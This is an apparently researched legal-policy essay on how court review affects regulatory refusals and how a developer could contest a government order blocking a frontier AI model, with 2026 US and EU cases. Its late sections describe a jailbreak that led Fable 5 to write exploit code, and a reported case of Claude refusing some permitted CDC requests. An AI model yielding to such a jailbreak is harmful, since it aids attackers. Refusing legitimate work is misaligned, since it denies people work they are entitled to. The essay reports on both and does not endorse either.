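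In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) counted the rules that the Department of the Interior put out for public comment between 1950 and 1990. They chose a department whose main agencies had existed throughout that period. They found 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules. If strict judicial review had discouraged officials, the department should have proposed and finalized fewer rules after the mid-1970s.

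The Interior Department didn't propose fewer rules as court review became stricter. It issued between 40 and 70 proposals in a typical year around 1960, more than 100 a year in 1976–78, when review was probably strictest, and a record 136 in 1988. The Fish and Wildlife Service went from 15 or 20 proposals a year in the 1960s to more than 50 in the 1980s, while the Bureau of Indian Affairs issued noticeably fewer. The department as a whole took only slightly longer to finish a rule than before.

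*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee 2010) covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. The researchers wrote that their results "largely disconfirm" the claim that procedural requirements slow rulemaking. The requirements even seemed to speed up some rules, though this effect weakened and might reverse for proposals that had been pending a long time.

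Pierce (2014), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that they had studied the wrong rules. He argued that judges slow down the few rules that cost an industry a great deal of money, not routine ones about hunting seasons, and that every study of the costly rules has found long delays. Counting from the published proposal also leaves out the years that officials spend preparing it to withstand a lawsuit. According to Pierce, studies that include this time put the total at six to eight years.

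Pierce is right that an average can hide the cases that matter. Yackee and Yackee accept that some rules took a very long time, and give OSHA's failed attempt to set ergonomic standards as a possible example. Their count would also have missed what happened at NHTSA after 2000, when the agency kept issuing rules but they required little. However, their work shows that a general threat of lawsuits didn't paralyse American agencies. A refusal that deprives a large company of its main product looks more like one of Pierce's costly rules than a rule setting a hunting season, so his criticism carries more weight here than in a debate about regulation as a whole.

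Pierce argued in the 1990s that an agency would seldom write rules if it expected courts to strike down half of them. Studies, including his own later comparison, found that courts strike down closer to one in three. Because officials act on the odds they expect, a regulator that overestimated its chance of losing by this much would refuse Corran only if the chance of harm were above 22%, instead of 18.8%.

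### Wetland permits

In the United States, a landowner who wants to build on a wetland generally needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. In *Bureaucratic Decisions and the Composition of the Lower Courts*, Canes‐Wrone (2003) examined 18,331 of the Corps's permit decisions from 1988 to 1996 and tested whether they depended on which judges sat in the federal courts that might hear a challenge.

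The Corps was 14% less likely to grant a permit where the lower courts were more liberal by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical variation between them. Liberal judges were presumably more sympathetic to environmental groups suing over a permit and less sympathetic to developers suing over a refusal. The study looked for an influence that judges had without anyone needing to sue, which is what a chill requires.

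The result also supports the idea that the threat of a lawsuit can raise or lower the chance of refusal. Under the same law, developers were more likely to get a permit in districts with conservative judges and less likely in districts with liberal ones. A regulator under pressure from both sides might decide much as it would without courts, or might lean towards the side it expects local judges to favour.

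The size of the effect should be treated with some caution, because a state with liberal judges probably also has voters and politicians who care more about wetlands, and it is hard to separate their influence from the judges'. The stakes of an ordinary wetland permit are also small compared with those of a new drug or a reactor. Still, this is much better evidence about licensing than the history of any single agency.

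There seems to be no comparable survey asking licensing officials how often they have dropped a refusal because they expected to be sued. Coglianese's work at the EPA in the 1990s suggests that the threat would not trouble many of them, since EPA staff regarded lawsuits as part of the job.

### Doing nothing

A regulator that writes rules can give in to the threat of a lawsuit by doing nothing, which leaves the product on sale. Nobody at the EPA had to sign a document approving asbestos. But if Corran's reviewers do nothing, the tablet stays off the market. To give in, one of them has to sign an approval for a drug that the reviewers think is too dangerous, and will be an obvious person to blame if patients die.

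This difference should make a licensing regulator less likely than the agencies in most of these studies to be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit. It disappears if the law lets applicants go ahead when the regulator doesn't act in time. The European Commission has to act before its deadline to stop a merger, and under the 1976 chemicals law a company could start production after 90 days unless the EPA intervened. A government that wanted its licensing regulator to withstand the threat of lawsuits would do well to avoid automatic approvals.

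The record of refusals fits this reasoning. The FDA refused Vanda's jet-lag drug a second time in January 2026, less than five months after losing in court over the same application. The NRC also refused Honeywell's exemption again after losing in court. The FDA kept refusing flavoured e-cigarettes while dozens of manufacturers sued.

These cases can't show how often other officials backed down, because an official who backs down leaves no refusal to count. An agency may also refuse to give way to a company that has already sued, to avoid encouraging others to sue. A threat may work better on a regulator that has never been to court than on one with a large legal department and a good record in court.

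### Delay and withdrawal

Officials who fear a lawsuit can also put off a decision. If Corran's reviewers keep asking for more analyses, the tablet stays off the market just as it would after a refusal, but the company has no final order to challenge. It could still sue over the delay. If the chance of that is 20% and the lawsuit would cost the agency the same as before, the expected cost of a lawsuit is 2.2 units for a delay, compared with 8.8 for a refusal. With these numbers, the officials would never formally refuse a drug. They would delay every drug with more than a 12.2% chance of harm and approve the rest.

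A fall in formal refusals can greatly overstate how much more lenient the threat of a lawsuit makes regulators. Even if refusals disappeared altogether, only drugs with a 10% to 12.2% chance of harm would wrongly reach patients. Applicants would bear much of the burden instead, because they would wait for an answer without getting reasons that a court could check.

The EPA's handling of new chemicals comes close to this. The agency banned almost none outright, but companies withdrew their notices for more than 1,600, sometimes after officials had told them that controls were coming. Often the EPA had asked for tests, and the company doubted the chemical would earn enough to pay for them. The agency issued orders requiring precautions or testing for more than 1,200 others. The withdrawals and orders probably protected the public about as well as bans would have, and at less cost.

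In the early 1980s the EPA negotiated voluntary testing agreements with chemical companies instead of writing testing rules. In 1984 a federal judge in New York held that the agency could not use these agreements in place of the procedure Congress had laid down. The EPA responded with a more formal kind of agreement, made in public and in writing. The new agreements covered about 60 chemicals, and testing usually began in less than a year. Nobody seems to have challenged them in court by 2005, although the EPA's own lawyers admitted that their legality was "not free from doubt".

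### Does review improve the decisions?

Defenders of judicial review say that a regulator that expects to have to explain itself will think harder before it refuses. The EU's experience gives them some support. After the Airtours ruling, the Commission set up a working group to study what had gone wrong. Duso and colleagues found that after the 2004 reform the Commission's decisions became slightly more predictable and less likely to act against mergers that investors thought harmless. The court deserves some of the credit if the Commission's defeats there hastened the reform.

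The American cases are less encouraging. After Eric Friedman's first lawsuit, the FAA wrote two paragraphs explaining why it wanted readings from a glucose monitor, but it would have kept the requirement either way. After losing in court, the FDA began reading e-cigarette companies' marketing plans, but it kept refusing their applications. In both cases officials took more care and the applicants learned why they had been refused, which has some value, but it is hard to say that either decision became more accurate.

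Careful reasons help only if the regulator can get the evidence that judges want. The EPA spent ten years on asbestos and still lost in court. NHTSA could not show that a technology worked on the road while carmakers declined to install it. Where the applicant has the burden of proof, it mostly has to solve this problem itself, and the regulator can improve its chances in court just by explaining what evidence is missing. Corran's reviewers would need to say how many patients on the blood thinner would have been enough, and why 120 weren't.

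## Which laws would govern a lawsuit over a refused AI model?

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both can still block a release. The US Commerce Department can use export controls, which Congress has exempted from ordinary judicial review. The European Commission can order a model off the EU market, but has to defend the order in court. Several bills before Congress would give American officials more direct powers. A developer could also argue that requiring approval before release violates its right to free speech. If it won that argument, the government would lose most of the legal advantages it has in drug and reactor cases.

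### Where a government can stop a release now

California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers, but their laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). State officials can seek penalties from a developer that breaks these laws, but they don't approve models, so they can't refuse one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus forming around the same approach.

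China comes closest to requiring a licence. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Officials call this a filing, but in practice they decide whether the service can launch. Chinese law lets companies sue over a refused licence, though few developers would want to test in court whether that covers a filing.

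National data-protection authorities in the EU can order a company to stop processing personal data, which can shut down a chatbot in one country. The company can appeal the order in that country's courts.

### Export controls

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad, or to release technology to a foreigner inside the United States. It can also privately "inform" a company by letter that a particular activity needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) names this Act as the most likely basis for the June 2026 order that made Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models, and calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

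The Act removes most of the usual ways to challenge such an order. Under section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the department's work under the Act "shall not be subject to" the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act on rulemaking, formal hearings and judicial review. A judge therefore can't set a refusal aside for being arbitrary and capricious. Honeywell, Friedman and Solondz all won because an agency had explained its decision badly, and none of them could have used that argument here. The department can also apply a test it has never published for comment, whereas the FDA lost the *NicQuid* case for doing so.

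A developer can still ask the Under Secretary who runs the department's export bureau to reconsider. After that, it could sue in a federal trial court, but only on two kinds of claim.

The developer could claim that the department had exceeded its powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on a list of firms that Americans can't supply without a licence. The D.C. Circuit considered the claim but required the company to show that the department had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and the company lost. In its 2025 decision on the Texas nuclear waste store, the Supreme Court called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

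An AI developer would have a better argument than the textile company had. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers, not the software. The department had long advised that letting a customer use software in the cloud does not export it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order extended export law to the mere use of a model. In an ordinary case after *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide what the statute covers and might well agree with the developer.

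In this kind of case, however, the department needs only a plausible reading of the Act, and it has one. The Act also covers Americans' activities connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Officials could argue that a model might help with those activities if users got around its safeguards.

The developer could also claim that the order was unconstitutional, because courts don't assume that Congress meant to bar such claims unless the statute is very clear. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm sites near a Navy facility in Oregon, under a law that barred courts from reviewing his decision. The D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that Ralls could still claim a violation of due process, and that the government should have shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The judges did not consider whether the wind farms were dangerous.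 A developer might likewise win a summary of the evidence and a chance to answer it, but the government might well issue the same order again.

A company could get a formal hearing by defying the order, since the Act requires a hearing before the department imposes a civil penalty. Few executives would try it, because a wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Export control law protects a refusal from lawsuits better than any other law described here. But it is meant to keep technology from foreigners, so a developer could in principle keep selling a banned model to Americans if it could reliably identify them.

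### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies directly to general-purpose models. Developers don't need approval, but they have duties such as documenting their models. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk when training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission could start using these powers in August 2026.

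Article 93 sets a clearer test for requesting safeguards than for requesting that a model be withdrawn. The Commission can request steps to reduce a risk only if its evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a withdrawal wherever that is "necessary and appropriate". A developer would argue that a withdrawal can't require less evidence than a request for better safeguards. That argument would have a good chance of succeeding, because EU law requires any measure to be proportionate to its aim.

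The developer would sue in the General Court within two months, as a drug company would after a refusal. EU courts review only binding acts, so the Commission might object that it had only made a request. Judges would almost certainly treat the request as binding, because a developer that ignores it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission would have to justify its decision, because the developer never had to apply for anything. But it would probably need less evidence than an American regulator with the same burden, because it could rely on the precautionary principle, as the EU did against Pfizer. Judges would review its technical assessment for manifest error.

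The model would normally stay off the market during the case. The court's president can suspend a decision, but only if the developer would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and lost revenue doesn't usually count. By the time the court ruled, the developer would probably have replaced the model.

Most disputes may never lead to a lawsuit, because the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" before it requests anything, and can make the developer's promises binding instead of restricting the model.

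### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that six members introduced in July, has the most detailed review terms of the American proposals. LegiScan's page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the six, has since revised the bill, but the terms below are from the July text.

The bill wouldn't create a licence for models. Large developers would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model, but the bill states no grounds on which officials could reject a complete statement. The independent organisations that would assess the biggest developers' safety measures would need licences, and could be refused them.

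The Secretary of Commerce could, however, issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model, even one its developer was using only internally, but only if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this in one of several ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

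The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On one reading, the risk has to be present or impending, but the disaster itself doesn't have to be close. The Secretary could then suspend any model that is dangerous today, even if nobody expects an attack this year. A developer would argue that Congress can't have meant that in a section about emergencies. Judges would choose between these readings without deferring to the Secretary, and their choice could decide most cases.

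Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1, effective immediately. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before serving the order, but could skip this if the risk was too urgent. The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until April 10 to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order lapses on April 15, which leaves five days to replace it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

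At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. In drug and reactor licensing, the applicant has the burden of proof instead. The bill doesn't define adequate evidence. In federal contracting, where officials need it to suspend a contractor suspected of fraud, the term means enough information for a reasonable belief. Courts have compared it to the probable cause that police need for an arrest, which is well below the "more likely than not" standard of the benzene case. The Secretary could also choose the hearing officer.

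Even so, the developer with 1,000 clean tests would do better here than in a licensing case. The Secretary probably couldn't suspend its system just because the tests didn't rule out a failure rate of 3 in 1,000. The Secretary would need some positive sign of danger, such as a reliable way around the safeguards.

A court couldn't review the provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on a claim that the section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the order lapse on April 15, the developer could lose more than six weeks of sales without a judge seeing the evidence. The Secretary couldn't then issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

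After a final order, the developer could sue only in the federal trial court in Washington, so it couldn't choose a court with friendlier judges, as R.J. Reynolds did. The court would apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test, and the order would stay in force unless the judge paused it. The bill directs judges to move quickly, but if a case took 17 months, as Nostrum's did, the Secretary would have to renew the order five times to keep the model suspended throughout.

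A developer with new evidence could apply to have the order lifted, which would be faster than suing. The Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the risk. The owners of the Byron reactor similarly won their licence by producing the missing evidence instead of going to court. Ignoring the order could cost the developer $10 million a day, and the developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that a final order was invalid.

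The bill would also stop officials, including the President, from using any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction that bypassed the section, a remedy export law now denies. But the Commerce Department could still issue an export order for another stated reason, such as keeping technology from a rival country. The developer would then have to persuade a judge that catastrophic risk had been a substantial part of the department's reason.

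The assessors might be easier to threaten than the Secretary. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill protects assessors from claims for losses that a catastrophe causes, but it doesn't clearly protect them from a claim by a developer that blames a mistaken report for lost sales.

### Bills that would require approval

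A law requiring approval before release would expose AI developers to the kind of refusal that drug companies face. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as requiring approval before the release of an advanced model. In 2025, senators had proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have kept advanced AI systems off the market until they met federal safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

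Other proposals seem closer to the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers. Three House members released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. When they published the outline in November, they had promised "due process" and an emergency power over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That standard sounds harder to meet than the FRONTIER Act's definition because the danger itself must be immediate. But one sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release, which would suggest a burden on the developer.

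AI companies have a strong interest in which legal model Congress follows. Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that pairs a power to block models with a duty of care for developers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the emergency powers in the proposals from Congress and California depend on undefined triggers. A vague trigger would help the Secretary on questions of judgement, but it would also give the developer more to dispute.

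If Congress required approval and wrote nothing about lawsuits, the usual American rules would apply, and they favour the regulator. A developer would generally have six years to sue in a federal trial court, but as the applicant it would normally have the burden of proof.

The standard a model had to meet would matter as much as the burden of proof. A licensing law could borrow the standard in the FRONTIER Act, although the bill uses it only for outside assessments. Under that standard, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. Nobody can measure the benefits or the risk well, so whoever had the burden of proof would probably lose.

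### Is releasing a model speech?

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from speaking until an official approves. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court struck down the censorship system under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. It held that a censor must prove that the film is unprotected and go to court promptly to keep it off the screen, and that a judge must then decide quickly.

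If a court applied those rules to AI models, the regulator would lose most of the advantages that let the FDA refuse a drug. It would have to sue the developer, and if the evidence was inconclusive, the model would go on sale. Judges would decide for themselves whether the restriction was justified, not just whether the official had been reasonable. They would probably strike down the FRONTIER Act's 45-day order, because no court could review whether the evidence supported it.

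The developer would first have to show that releasing a model is speech, and some software cases support that argument. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program online. A Ninth Circuit panel held in 1999 that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. These cases also matter for export orders on AI models, because developers can still bring constitutional claims even though export law bars ordinary judicial review.

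A model's answers are a harder case, because nobody at the company chose the words. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered this question in a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The company argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote, but the judge wasn't prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expressive, though Justice Barrett suggested that the answer might differ if a company left those choices to an AI. In favor of treating a model's answers as speech, developers do train their models to answer some questions and decline others, and people read the answers for information, much as they would read a book.

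The government would reply that a safety licence regulates what a product does. The FDA already reviews software that interprets medical scans, although its output is a report in words and pictures. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at the program's ability to break the locks. A court that followed *Corley* would ask whether the licensing rule served a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and whether it restricted much more speech than necessary. The government would have to justify the rule but might not have to sue over each refusal, because the Supreme Court held in 2002 that permit systems don't need *Freedman*'s safeguards if they ignore the content of speech.

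The outcome of a free-speech claim would probably depend on why the regulator refused the model. If it refused a model for breaking into computer networks when a user gives it a target, it would be regulating conduct, and the claim would be weak. The claim would be much stronger if the regulator refused a model for explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, because it would be objecting to the content of an answer.

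The government could still win the virus case. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even though the advice was speech. The Court gave weight to the government's judgement about national security. The FRONTIER Act would also avoid some of the difficulty because it would not count risks from information already public in a similar form.

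How a developer releases its model could also matter. A developer that publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has a claim much like Bernstein's, since others can study and adapt them. One that sells access to an agent that books flights and writes code looks more like a company selling a service.

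## When governments have restricted AI companies, have they sued?

Some have sued, but usually not when a government had shut off their product. When the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models in June 2026, the company negotiated, and its customers had access again within three weeks. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon in two courts over another restriction, and has since won in one and lost in the other. Elon Musk's xAI has sued two American states, and OpenAI has fought a privacy fine in Italy.

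### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to find and fix weaknesses in software.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing them.

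Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions the letter relied on. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses were of concern.

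Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global (2026)). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but the bureau can send this kind of letter without their approval.

### The disputed jailbreak

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

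David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side in public. By his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, which he thought serious enough to help make a cyberweapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the export order was a reluctant last resort. Kessler later said that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and not on a phone call. (The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the White House.)

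Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives a different account and does not mention any earlier request to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the vulnerabilities found this way were minor and already known. After reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, the company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

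The comparison with other models comes from Anthropic, but it is specific enough that the government could have refuted it if it was wrong, and no official seems to have tried. Many outside experts sided with the company. The law firm Steptoe describes an open letter in which security leaders argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it.

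Still, the comparison covers only what the technique produced in one report. Fable 5 had the same abilities as Mythos 5 underneath its safeguards, and Anthropic said Mythos 5 was better at exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. An official could reasonably worry that someone more persistent than Amazon's researchers would get further.

The order didn't specify what Anthropic had to prove, and the question was never settled. If Anthropic had to show that nobody could get past its safeguards, it had already conceded the point at launch, when it said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible and that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. The Amazon report was weak evidence if the government instead had to show that someone had obtained something dangerous that other models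 didn't offer.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic called the order "a misunderstanding" and said it was working to restore access. It had long accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to set out a transparent process. Over the next two weeks it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, to catch the reported technique. The classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

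On June 26 the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the order altogether, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

Besides promising a repair, Anthropic offered the government early access to its most capable future models, staff to help test them, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for government research. In his letter lifting the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. As Spencer Fane notes, the letter doesn't define such a failure or guarantee Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal.

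### Why Anthropic didn't sue

Anthropic doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it considered suing. When a customer sued instead, the company responded by repeating its thanks to the administration for "their ongoing partnership" in settling the matter.

It had a respectable legal argument that letting someone use a model over the internet isn't an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests the law didn't already cover it. But courts have so little power to review export orders that having the better reading of the statute might not have been enough to win.

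Timing was probably a bigger obstacle. That March, Anthropic had asked two courts for urgent help against the Pentagon. One granted it after 17 days, and the other refused after four weeks. The export order lasted only 18 days, so even if Anthropic had sued immediately and won as quickly as it did in the first case, the order would have ended only about a day sooner.

The government also wanted a settlement. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a long ban on a leading American model could shake confidence in the whole industry. Anthropic could also give officials what they had asked for. It didn't believe the jailbreak was dangerous, but blocking it took only two weeks of work and annoyed some programmers.

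Anthropic settled, which left the question of whether using a model is an export open for everybody else. A ruling that it isn't would have helped every American developer, but only Anthropic would have had the lawyers' fees and lost sales. In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the voluntary testing scheme. OpenAI had already agreed, at the government's request, to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers first, and it didn't sue either.

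### The customer that sued

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes software lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases. It depended on Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, so the order shut them out even on a narrow reading. On June 23 it sued the federal government in Washington and asked the court to strike the order down. The complaint described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

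Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under three statutes, listed in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Two of those arguments looked weak. One relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which is little use against an export order. The other relied on an emergency-powers law that forbids controls on "informational materials", which Legion said included Fable 5, but the department's letter hadn't invoked that law. Legion's best argument was that access isn't an export, which Anthropic could also have argued.

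The court never had to decide, because the department lifted the order a week after Legion filed, and Legion had dropped the case by the end of July, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The lawsuit may have added a little pressure, but the talks had already been under way for more than a week when Legion filed, and the department granted its partial exemption for Mythos 5 only three days after the filing.

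The case does show that even if a developer negotiates, its customers may still sue the regulator. Retailers joined R.J. Reynolds's challenge to the FDA, and far more businesses build on an AI model than sell one brand of e-cigarette. But a customer's case normally ends as soon as the developer settles.

### The Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also began with negotiations that failed. The military had used Claude since 2024, under a policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do in surveillance.

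On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it didn't, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February orders, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

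Hegseth had used two statutes that Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, so on March 9 it sued over one in San Francisco and over the other in the D.C. Circuit. In both cases it claimed that the government was punishing it for its opinions, in violation of the First Amendment, that the government had given it no chance to respond, and that the designation was arbitrary and went beyond the statute.

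The San Francisco court moved faster. Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (Law360, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al*, 2026). On August 27 she gave Anthropic a final judgment on nearly all its claims (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

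Lin found the government's record "slim". Its whole justification was in a four-page memo, which it wrote after two of the three measures were in place. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to its models once the military was using them, but the government no longer made that claim. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press.

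The government's conduct made this harder to believe. Days before calling Anthropic a security risk, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security. Immediately afterwards, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract with the company and told it "we are very close here". Officials also admitted procedural errors, and Lin held that these were not harmless.

### The opposite result in Washington

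In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military purchasing during a war. It sped up the case but did not rule until September 25, six and a half months after Anthropic filed. It upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

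The majority and the dissent disagreed mainly about the definition of a supply-chain risk. The statute covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" a system, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this language referred to spies and saboteurs. Judge Katsas, for the majority, read "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, so the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson replied that Congress was worried about people who act in secret and with bad intent. On the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would count as a risk.

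CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) sides with Henderson. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson's argument is still strong. A supplier that states its terms openly and offers to help its customer switch to a competitor, as Anthropic did, does not act like a typical saboteur.

The majority had a practical worry, which Katsas described as "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Neither side in the California case disputed that Anthropic couldn't enforce its policy by technical means or see how the military was using Claude, so a deliberate shutdown is hard to imagine. But a model can also refuse a task because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the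 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic resolved the problem. The risk was real, but the Pentagon could have dealt with it by buying a different model.

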